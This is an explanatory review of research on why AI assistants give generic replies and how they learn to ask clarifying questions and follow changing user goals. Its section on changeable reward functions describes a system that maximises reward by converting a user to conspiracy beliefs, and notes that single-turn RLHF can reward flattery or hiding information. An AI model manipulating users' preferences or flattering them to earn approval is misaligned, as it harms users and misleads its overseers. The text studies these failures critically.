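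This narrowness can also limit what a model learns in the next round of training. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four replies to each request, as a developer collecting comparisons might, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one with survival values. A person who wants a traditional reply can't express that preference if the set doesn't include one. When the researchers instead asked one model for four replies that represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

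The difference also affected training. The researchers had a language-model judge choose replies as if it held one of the four values, then trained models on its choices. Models trained on choices from ordinary sets of replies, even sets drawn from 21 different models, beat their original versions only about as often as chance. Models trained on choices from the deliberately varied sets beat theirs in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The researchers then used varied sets to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, many of whom judged the same prompts.

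People also differ in how they want an assistant to behave in general. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary assistant. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached a quarter. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as expert consensus, a presentation of all sides, or unpopular facts.

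Low percentages are not evidence of conflict, because the answers averaged 40 words and someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it. The percentages also depend on how the answers were categorised, and two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The clearer evidence of conflict comes from values that some people requested and others rejected. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against.

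Many answers also gave a default with an exception. One person wrote that the assistant "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A comparison between two replies can't record such a rule, because it shows only what the person prefers in one situation, not what would change that preference.

Both surveys measure lasting differences in values and taste, but neither followed people as they worked on their own tasks. The three writers might all hold the same values and still disagree, so their disagreement would add to the differences the surveys measure.

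### Why the replies are generic

People differ and models resemble each other, but this doesn't prove that pooling people's preferences caused the resemblance. People's choices in the five-country survey centred on balanced replies, so training that faithfully averaged them would probably have produced balanced replies. The models leaned to one side instead, which averaging alone doesn't explain. The people who supplied the training comparisons may have differed from the public, or the sampled replies may have offered them too little choice.

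Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation that would hold even if everyone wanted the same thing. People tend to like text that feels familiar, so raters may favour the more typical of two equally good replies. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies from a public dataset, where human raters had given both replies in each pair the same mark for correctness. They measured how typical each reply was by the probability a base model gave to its words. Raters judged the more typical reply more helpful on average, and the result held with two base models.

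In their account, a reply's score is its real usefulness u plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log p, where p is the base model's probability for the reply. Training then multiplies p by exp(k × score), as in the idealised version described earlier, where a larger k means a weaker penalty for drifting. The trained model's probability for a reply is therefore proportional to

p^(1 + kα) × exp(k × u)

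If several replies are equally useful, only the first factor separates them, and any positive α widens the gaps between them. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Suppose a base model gives three equally useful replies probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α at 0.57, a k of 1 changes these to about 59%, 27% and 14%, and a k of 10 gives the favourite 97%. (The estimate used an average per word fragment and the formula uses the whole reply, so the example only shows the direction and possible size of the effect.)

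The test doesn't account for differences in usefulness between equally correct replies. Familiar phrasing can be easier to follow, so a rater who rewards it may be judging helpfulness well. Rewarding clarity would narrow a model's replies just as a bias toward familiar phrasing would.

Pretraining also contributes, since the base model determines which reply is the initial favourite, but it can't be the whole cause because models usually become more uniform after post-training. In an extreme case, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt called for a choice among equally likely options, models picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces this to post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, through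 each stage. Two versions trained with the same sequence of methods but different data ended up with different amounts of variety, so the methods alone don't determine how varied a model's output will be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that training on examples can make output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

Training can narrow a model's range of solutions even without human raters. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) examines training on checkable tasks, where every correct answer earns the same reward. If one way of solving a problem is slightly more common at the start, the model uses it more often and is rewarded for it more often, which makes it more common still. Rare solutions eventually stop appearing, so training can no longer reinforce them.

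Models can still produce some of the variety they seem to have lost. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five replies with their probabilities, instead of a single reply, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked no better than asking for all the answers the model could give. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the probabilities. It also doesn't favour the familiarity explanation over the others, because a model narrowed by pooling could also list its less likely replies.

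Deliberate caution is unlikely to explain why models produce such similar metaphors about time or slogans for phone cases, since these requests don't call for caution. The incentive that Obj-Disco found in the helpfulness reward model even favoured discussing illegal acts more freely. Caution could matter more on contested subjects, and some of the people who objected to guardrails described AI output as "watered down". Their complaints don't show whether a safety rule was responsible. Researchers could find out by training the same model with and without the rule and comparing its replies to harmless and contested requests.

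Separating pooling from familiarity requires comparisons from the same person. A reward model trained on one person's choices should still favour the typical reply if the cause is raters' liking for familiar text, but that preference should weaken if the cause is pooling, because the data no longer mixes people who want different things. Community Alignment could support a version of this test, although the median person made only 67 comparisons, so researchers would probably have to group people with similar choices. They would also need requests where the most familiar reply differs from the most widely acceptable one, whereas for the three writers the mild mixture may well be both.

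## Training experiments: why models guess instead of asking, and how that can be changed

A model with a generic default could still serve all three writers if it first asked what kind of feedback they wanted. But when Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2024 on real and invented requests, it answered directly far more often than it asked, even when the request left out something important. Language models could detect incomplete requests when told to look for them, and could ask about the gaps when told to ask, so a lack of ability doesn't explain this. The researchers suspected that training had taught models to undervalue questions.

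### What a question is worth

In the earlier example, three types of writer are equally common, and a reply is worth 1 if it is the right specialised one, 0 if it is a wrong one and 0.4 if it is the generic mixture. The mixture is the best immediate reply. If the assistant asks first, it can give each writer the right reply, which is worth 1 minus c, where c is the burden on the writer of reading and answering the question. Asking is therefore better whenever c is below 0.6.

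The limit on c is lower when the assistant can guess the goal. If 90% of the people who send this request want their grammar fixed, the grammar reply is worth 0.9 on average, and asking is better only if c is below 0.1. A model that asked about every request would often waste people's time.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, state the general rule, leaving out the cost:

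value of asking = average over possible answers of (best expected utility after the answer) − best expected utility now

This gives 0.6 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. A question has no value if no answer would change the reply. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the type of wood in the table may not matter, but it matters a lot if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

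A labeler who compares single replies may score a question 0 because it contains no feedback on the draft. Even a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right would then score higher on average. This would be true even if the writer could answer the question without effort, because the labeler judges the reply before the next turn, when the question would help.

Herlihy and colleagues add that labelers may misjudge what users want. Suppose labelers believe that 90% of writers want grammar fixed, while the real users are evenly split, and c is 0.2. Labelers who followed the whole conversation would still prefer the immediate grammar reply, because they would value it at 0.9 and the question at 0.8. For the real users, that reply is worth only 1/3 on average, while the question is still worth 0.8. Showing labelers more of the conversation therefore isn't enough if they are wrong about what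 users want.

The paper expresses both problems in a formal model called a partially observable decision process. Each conversation starts with a goal that the assistant can't see and a request that reveals only part of it. The assistant's policy is a rule that takes the conversation so far and produces the next message. Utility, written U, depends on the hidden goal and everything said. The two kinds of training then maximise different quantities:

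- The best policy maximises the average of U(goal, whole conversation) over real users.
- Standard RLHF maximises the average of U(goal, request, one reply) over the goals that labelers have in mind.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes an "assistance game" in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it. Standard RLHF treats the reward as already known, and because each episode has only one reply, the assistant never benefits from learning more about the person it is helping.

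### Prompting a model to ask

Herlihy and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4, so they tested whether different instructions would improve its results. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four constraints, such as suitability for a certain age group, but mentioned only some of them in the first message. The researchers scored GPT-4 on the share of constraints that its recommended films met. When they told it to ask up to three questions first, it scored zero on the first turn, but on the second it scored much higher than when it answered directly, especially if the user had mentioned at most one constraint.

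Asking also gave the user less to read. Direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest replies, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra recommendations. But reply length doesn't include the user's effort in answering a question, so it understates the burden of asking.

The researchers then tried three ways of getting the model to ask only when it should. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information made little difference. Telling it to ask about important missing factors, and otherwise to answer, worked better. With this prompt, GPT-4 mostly asked more than three questions when the request was very vague, fewer when it was clearer, and none when it was complete. Using the prompt for the first turn only worked best.

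The third method used past conversations and their final scores. For a new request, it found the five most similar earlier ones, checked which type of reply had led to the best outcome, and instructed GPT-4 to use that type. This did slightly better than the prompt. But the past conversations were simulated too, and the simulated user answered every relevant question truthfully in a fixed format.

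Instructions may not work as well elsewhere. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. A developer's written rule about when to ask could have the same problem if the model hasn't learned what makes a question useful.

### Judging a reply by what happens next

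A simple change to training is to judge a model's clarifying question only after the user has answered it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) call these judgements double-turn preferences in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They used short factual questions, many of which have several correct answers depending on what the person meant. For instance, "football" refers to different sports in different countries.

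For each query, the researchers created one simulated user for every answer that human annotators had accepted. The model proposed six clarifying questions, each simulated user responded to them, and a second model gave a final answer. Each question's score was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization to favour higher-scoring questions. In one version, the options compared also included a direct answer.

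If the three writers were the simulated users, an immediate reply about grammar would satisfy one of them, and a good question would satisfy all three. Direct answers win ties, so the model learns not to ask when every user wants the same thing. This rule discourages questions only very slightly, because a question still wins if it satisfies even one more user than a direct answer.

The table shows results for three small models on 1,960 test queries. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

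| System | Model turns | F1, Llama 2 | F1, Llama 3 | F1, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on single-turn scores | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on double-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on double-turn preferences | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

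The third and fourth systems learned from the same pairs of questions, and only the ranking method differed. An ordinary reward model, which judged each question without seeing what followed, was worse at picking the useful ones. This supports part of Herlihy and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't test the other part, that single-turn judges prefer answers over questions, because every candidate was a question.

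The gains are probably larger than real users would see. Asking raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous queries with only one correct answer. The researchers conclude that questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user already knew the answer, which a real person asking a factual question usually doesn't, and its responses may have contained hints. The researchers removed responses that stated the answer outright, but this wouldn't catch subtler clues.

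Learning when to ask proved harder than learning what to ask. The choices of the Llama 2 model that could decide whether to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. The model was somewhat better at identifying when its direct answer would be enough, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choice.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this approach to longer conversations and put an explicit price on the user's effort. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

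task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score

The task score measures how close the final result is to a reference, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. Tokens are the word fragments that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each one. A language-model judge assigns the engagement score.

In one of their cases, a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about such choices first. The code scored higher under an ordinary reward, in which a language model judged immediate helpfulness, but the forward-looking reward was higher for the question, especially when it included two or three further turns.

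The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask follow-up questions. One trained version solved 13.0% of coding problems, up from 11.0%, and 16.5% of maths problems, up from 12.5%. The paper's reported average improvement of 18.5% is relative, so the absolute gains are only a few percentage points. Conversations also became shorter, with model output in maths falling from about 2,900 to 2,370 tokens. A language-model judge rated the trained models 46.3% more interactive, but this is weaker evidence because the training reward included a similar rating.

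### Practice with simulated users

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 11 models asked questions without special training. A simulated traveller has preferences about flights, hotels and other bookings, and expresses them indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say only that their schedule is always tight. The traveller reveals a preference when the model asks about it, or at random if the conversation makes no progress for too long.

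When the models had to choose one option for each booking, they uncovered only 8% to 26% of the preferences through their own questions. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33 out of 1. When it could submit several options and only the best counted, the extra guesses raised its score to 0.71, even though the share of preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. Early guessing was common across the models, and asking too much was rare. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their successors may ask more.

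In the follow-up paper *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models on a version of this travel task and four other interactive tasks, then tested them on those five and three more. The models first imitated conversations produced by GPT-4o and then practised with a simulated user. It was difficult to decide how much credit a question should get, since a question may earn no reward itself but make a later reward possible. When the researchers credited each turn only with its own reward, training collapsed.

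The method that worked best gave every turn in a conversation the same credit and scored the conversation as

r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the first turn and γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If γ were 0.9, the right reply after one question would be worth 0.9 instead of 1, which is equivalent to a c of 0.1. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 over all eight tasks with this score, compared with 0.508 when the researchers simply added up the rewards.

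On the travel task, this model scored 0.57, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.17 for an untrained Qwen3 model four times its size. But the skill may not transfer far. On one task left out of training, which tests whether a model asks good questions about vague requests, the trained model scored 1.82 and the larger untrained model scored 1.83, though the untrained models already did fairly well on that task.

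Another way to solve the credit problem is to reward the question directly. Li and colleagues calculate how much the user's response raises the log-probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. If a response raises that probability from 1/3 to 0.9, the question earns about 1 point, and a vague question that leaves it at 1/3 earns nothing. A separate reward at the end depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. These rewards require a known correct answer and a label that marks the request as ambiguous, which a developer usually doesn't have for open-ended requests like the writers'.

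Pranav M R and colleagues avoid this difficulty by creating the gaps themselves. They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide 1 to 15 details, and rewrite the rest as a natural request for an image. The model questions a simulated user who has the full description but reveals only what the model asks about. The model then writes its own description and is rewarded according to the share of hidden details it includes.

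The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with 32 attempts at each request, and rewarded each attempt by how far it exceeded the group's average. This helps separate good questions from lucky guesses, because most attempts include the easily guessed details, which raises the average. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% for the original. When neither model could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the improvement came from better questions. Training with simulated users who might stop answering early had no clear added benefit.

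The model asked a set number of questions in training, so it practised choosing questions without having to decide when to stop. When tests let it decide, it often stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

### What asking costs people

Even a useful question takes time to answer, and a model that learns to ask more will also ask some unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and about 10% for the untrained model.

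Whether this is an improvement depends on how many requests are ambiguous and on c, the value lost by asking a question. Suppose 23% of requests are ambiguous, in line with Herlihy and colleagues' estimate for real requests, and the values from the draft example apply. A needed question then gains 0.6 − c, and an unneeded one loses c. At these rates, CollabLLM's extra questions are worthwhile on average if c is below roughly 0.23, provided users give useful answers.

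One study timed 201 people as they wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with an assistant. Those who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model, and 15.6% less than those whose assistant had only an instruction to ask questions. These figures imply that the instruction made the work take about 6% longer. One participant complained that the assistant with the instruction "asked me the same questions over and over", and another had to repeat information to CollabLLM. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show how many questions people would have tolerated if they could have stopped earlier.

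Pranav M R and colleagues let people decide when to stop answering an assistant's questions. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture. The assistant could ask up to 15 questions.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words of dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

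People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained model, although they read and wrote more words. Their images also improved more, as measured by comparing embeddings. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the researchers didn't measure whether people found the results more satisfying. Both models asked a question on every turn, so the study shows that better questions save time but doesn't compare asking with answering immediately.

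Some users can't answer even a well-chosen question. If only half of the writers know what kind of feedback they need, and the rest get the generic mixture, asking is worth 0.3 instead of 0.6 before subtracting c, so a model should ask only if c is below 0.3. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this problem in programming, where a user may know what a program should do but not which part of the code needs changing. The researchers estimate how much each type of missing information contributes to success across 700 incomplete tasks. They also examine what makes a question answerable, and train models to ask about details that matter to the task and that the user knows.

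Simulated users can make answering look harder or easier than it is. When Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user in a guessing game with people, the trained models' scores rose from about 0.6 to 0.78. The simulated user tended to say "yes", "no" or "maybe", whereas people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. The test had only five participants, according to Pranav M R and colleagues, and people may be less helpful when they are trying to finish their own work.

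The image study made questions unusually easy to answer, because participants could look at the target picture at any time. Pranav M R and colleagues note that people often delegate tasks before they have settled on what they want. A writer who asks for feedback on a draft has no finished version to consult, and may not be able to say what she wants until she sees a reply.

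## Studies of people: how goals form and change during a task

The calculations of the value of asking a user a question assumed that the user already has an answer. Often the user doesn't, a problem that researchers studying library searches, gambling and shopping described decades before language models were deployed as chatbots.

### People who cannot say what they lack

Typical search systems of the early 1980s compared a user's request with descriptions of documents and returned the closest matches. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argued that this "best-match" principle requires users to specify what they need, which they generally can't do. People search because they have noticed a gap in their knowledge, and they would usually need the missing knowledge to specify exactly what would fill it. A good answer may also look nothing like the request, because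 a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from what the user doesn't know.

The researchers called such a gap an anomalous state of knowledge, the "ASK" in their title. They interviewed people about the problems behind their searches and turned each description into a network of words that occurred close together. Of 35 people, only two had a gap that seemed to suit best-match search. This count relies on the researchers' intuition about the networks, so it is weak evidence of how often a search would have failed.

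They also expected the gap, and the person's view of her own problem, to change with each exchange, so they recommended systems that work in repeated rounds. Oddy's earlier program, THOMAS, didn't need a written query. It showed people documents and used their reactions to choose the next ones. An assistant could do something similar for a writer who can't describe the feedback she needs, by showing her one comment on the argument and one on the grammar and seeing which she takes up.

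### Preferences that form in answer to a question

The searchers had a real problem and couldn't describe its solution. Some psychologists made the stronger claim that a preference may not exist until someone asks for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed the evidence for this in 1995. In one study, he and Lichtenstein offered gamblers at a Las Vegas casino a pair of bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
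- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the gamblers priced the second higher about 88% of the time. Even among gamblers who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

The likely explanation is that pricing a gamble draws attention to the size of the prize, since both are amounts of money, while choosing between gambles draws attention to the chance of winning. In a later experiment, these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two. Neither the choice nor the price is obviously the gambler's real preference. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring preferences to architecture,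 which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what was already there. *Constructive consumer choice processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that because people have a limited capacity to process information, consumers often put a preference together in a way that depends on the task instead of consulting a ready-made one.

If that is right, a clarifying question can partly create the answer it gets. A writer who is asked "Do you want comments on the argument, or a proofread?" may choose between two options she hadn't been considering, while "What worries you most about this draft?" might lead her to a different request. Training a model to ask more questions therefore doesn't guarantee that it learns what the user wanted before being asked.

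The effect has limits. After years of trying, economists eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent. By analogy, someone who has submitted a dozen papers probably has firmer preferences about feedback than someone writing her first. Some goals, such as meeting a journal's word limit, are also set from outside and don't depend on how the person is asked.

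Constructed preferences may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people made a decision had returned to their starting point a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If an assistant saves a user's choice to their profile, the saved preference may soon be out of date.

### Criteria that people find by looking at results

Someone using a language model also has to imagine what it could produce, a difficulty Subramonyam and colleagues call the gulf of envisioning. The writer facing a hostile seminar might welcome a list of the ten objections she is most likely to hear, but she won't ask for one if it hasn't occurred to her that a model could write it.

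Thu and Kocaballi (2025), in *From Prompting to Partnering*, interviewed eight everyday users who had just asked ChatGPT questions from inside and outside their own fields, with up to two follow-up questions of each kind. Most participants usually began with simple, direct requests and learned from the replies what they needed to add. One who often asked about programming had found that giving details of the language and code structure they wanted led to fewer irrelevant answers. Participants had trouble judging replies in unfamiliar fields. One who asked about aerospace engineering found the answer comprehensive, but added, "I can't evaluate if it's actually accurate."

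Seven of the eight participants used GPT-3.5, and a better model should need fewer attempts. Difficulty judging an answer in an unfamiliar field may persist with better models, because it depends partly on what the user knows. A study this small can't show how common these difficulties are, and it doesn't separate people who discovered what they wanted from people who knew all along but had trouble phrasing it.

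*Who Validates the Validators?*, by Shankar and colleagues, describes a related problem called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading is also how they discover those criteria. Suppose a developer is checking 50 meeting summaries. She accepts ten that leave out the dates, then reads an eleventh in which the missing date makes the decision impossible to follow. From then on, she rejects any summary without dates. Unless she regrades the first ten, they will have been judged by a standard she no longer uses.

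Criteria drift also makes a user's satisfaction harder to interpret. A writer may approve the first reply because it meets her criteria, or because she hasn't yet seen anything that would lead her to form criteria.

### What records of real use show

Interviews and experiments can show how goals form, but not how often people change course in ordinary work. The richest public record of that comes from programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, assistants that can read, edit and run code by themselves. The sessions come from public projects whose developers had installed a logging tool made by Entire.io. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

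In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent on another 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. Pushback includes corrections, rejections such as "undo that", and reports that something doesn't work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns.

Users pushed back often, but a language-model judge still gave 87.5% of all sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. That figure is probably too high, because sessions whose output the user abandoned completely are missing from the data. The programmers were also early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of sessions came from Entire.io's own project.

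The labels warrant some caution. Two researchers refined their definitions on ten examples until they agreed on all of them, to guard against criteria drift. They then labelled 90 more independently and agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of cases. A language model, chosen partly for its low cost, labelled the whole dataset, but it matched the human labels on this question only 79% of the time. If its false alarms and misses were about equal in number, 45.7% is about right. The true rate could be as low as about 25% if every error were a false alarm, or as high as about 67% if every error were a miss.

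### Changed goals, late details and repairs

Even perfect labels wouldn't show how often people changed their goals. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, offer definitions that make the problem clearer. They describe a user's goal at each turn as a task, a set of details that define it, and the part of that set which the user has revealed so far. This gives three kinds of event:

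- In a reveal, the task and the details stay the same, and the user discloses another detail. Someone who asked for a restaurant in New York mentions that she is vegan.
- In a revision, the task stays the same but a detail she has already given changes, as when New York becomes Brooklyn.
- In a switch, the task itself changes, for example from finding a restaurant to booking a table, and some details carry over.

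When a user corrects the model's mistake, her goal stays the same. For example, if she asked for Brooklyn and got Manhattan, she repeats her request for Brooklyn.

Different reasons for a follow-up request can look identical in a log. Suppose a writer's second message to an assistant is "make it shorter". She may have had a word limit from the beginning and forgotten to mention it, in which case a question would have helped. She may have been happy with the length until she noticed the repetition, in which case an opening question would not have helped. Or the assistant may have added two paragraphs while fixing her commas, when it should have fixed only the commas.

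Research on constructed preferences suggests another possibility, that the writer hadn't thought about length until she read the reply. Her request would then be neither a reveal, because length wasn't part of her goal, nor a revision, because she had no earlier preference to change. Users probably form preferences this way often, and in a transcript their requests look exactly like reveals.

Baumann and colleagues gave their labelling model examples of corrections that include all these cases. "On second thought, skip the tests" changes the goal, "actually the API uses POST not GET" probably supplies a detail late, and "you changed the wrong file" repairs a mistake. But they told the model to count "change the button color to blue" as normal progress, even though the user may have changed her mind about the colour. The pushback rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which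 goals change.

A second set of labels captures changes in goals more directly. A language model classified the user in each session as mainly an "expert nitpicker" with a stable goal and precise corrections, a "vague requester", a "mind changer" who shifted the goal, or none of these. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code, and 8.0% of other sessions. Nitpickers were the most common type. In one session labelled as mind-changing, the user first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it.

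From these figures, a complete change of direction seems much rarer than pushback, but many smaller changes probably go uncounted. Each session gets one label for its dominant pattern, so a programmer who changes her mind once but mostly makes detailed corrections is still labelled a nitpicker. The labelling model also matched the human labels only 69% of the time, so the gap between 4.6% and 8.0% may not be real.

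Some details in the log fit the idea that people work out what they want by looking at the agent's work. Coding agents can present a plan before they change any code. The step that ends this planning stage made up about 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. People seem to redirect the agent often after reading its plan, though the log doesn't show whether the plan gave them a new idea or the agent had misunderstood their old one. Pushback was also unusually frequent, at 74%, in work on the visible parts of an interface. This may be because people need to see a design before they know whether they like it, but agents also have more trouble checking how a page looks than whether a test passes.

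To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask users, right after a message like "make it shorter", whether they already wanted that when they started. They would also need data from other kinds of work. Code often fails visibly, and programmers can often say exactly what is wrong, so repairs may make up a larger share of the pushback in programming than in essay writing.

### When the model's reply changes the goal

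Following a user's changed goal is harder to justify if the assistant caused the change, though it otherwise seems natural. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what a system should aim for when its actions can change what a person wants.

They describe a person at any moment by a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function R_θ gives the value of each action as someone in that state would judge it. Over H steps, the system tries to maximise

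R_θ(action 1) + R_θ(action 2) + … + R_θ(action H)

If θ never changes, this is the usual objective in reinforcement learning. If θ changes, someone has to decide whether to evaluate each step by the person's judgement before, during or after the change.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially doesn't want to see them and values being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who values each further one at 100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0 to the original Bob. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that moment, showing him three theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. It therefore scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone, although he objected at the start.

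| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, if there are at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a believer if he had started as one |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even with a single step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Every Bob who could exist | Leaves him alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

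The rule in the last row allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also rules out any influence that even one of those versions would reject. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages influence people might not want or is too cautious to be useful.

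Always trusting the earlier preference doesn't work either. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would dislike being one. A system that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and then encourage him to continue, however miserable he was.

The numbers in Bob's case don't show whether conspiracy theories are bad for him, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. For example, a writer might refuse any criticism of her essay's structure, read some anyway and be grateful for it. The formula can't distinguish her from Bob, so someone has to judge how the change came about, including whether the system gave her reasons or hid something from her.

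The cautious rule also compares the system with one that does nothing. That comparison makes sense for content that Bob never asked for, but it is less useful for a writer who has requested feedback, because silence doesn't help her and almost any useful reply could affect what she wants next.

Within a single task, a user's later preference should usually take priority over an earlier one. A writer who rereads her essay and then wants it shorter has learned something about it. The exception is a preference that formed because the reply narrowed what she considered. If the first thing she sees is the generic mixture, she may decide that general advice was what she needed, and her thumbs-up would then count as evidence for the default. Simon et al. found that such shifts can fade within minutes, so a developer could show her the mixture and a specialised reply side by side the next day to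 check whether she still prefers the mixture.

This problem becomes more serious as developers train models on longer conversations. Carroll and colleagues note that standard RLHF already resembles the "Bob at the end" rule, because people judge a reply after reading it, and that this can reward flattery or hiding information. A system trained on single-turn episodes can't learn a form of influence that takes five turns. Longer episodes remove this limit, although they can also capture harms that short ones miss, such as users losing trust in a recommender that shows clickbait. CollabLLM's training took several future turns into account, but its task score measured closeness to a fixed reference, so talking the user into a different goal couldn't raise that part of the reward. A reward based only on real users' satisfaction at the end of a conversation would lack this protection.

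## Simulated conversations: how models cope when the goal changes

A log of real coding sessions can show that a programmer changed course, but it seldom shows what she wanted at each moment, so it's hard to tell whether the assistant adapted. Tests with simulated users, like those in the training experiments, avoid this problem because researchers choose the user's goal, decide when it changes, and check the assistant's final answer against it.

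### One task given in pieces

The study that prompted much of this work, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), kept the user's goal fixed but revealed the details gradually. It split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing a function or querying a database, into small pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the facts one message at a time. The answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, but a model that answers before the user mentions melting will get three.

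The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, which produced over 200,000 conversations. When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. They kept about 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, so splitting the instruction lowered scores only slightly. Models also had an advantage in the piecemeal conversations, because they could try again after a wrong answer and any correct attempt counted.

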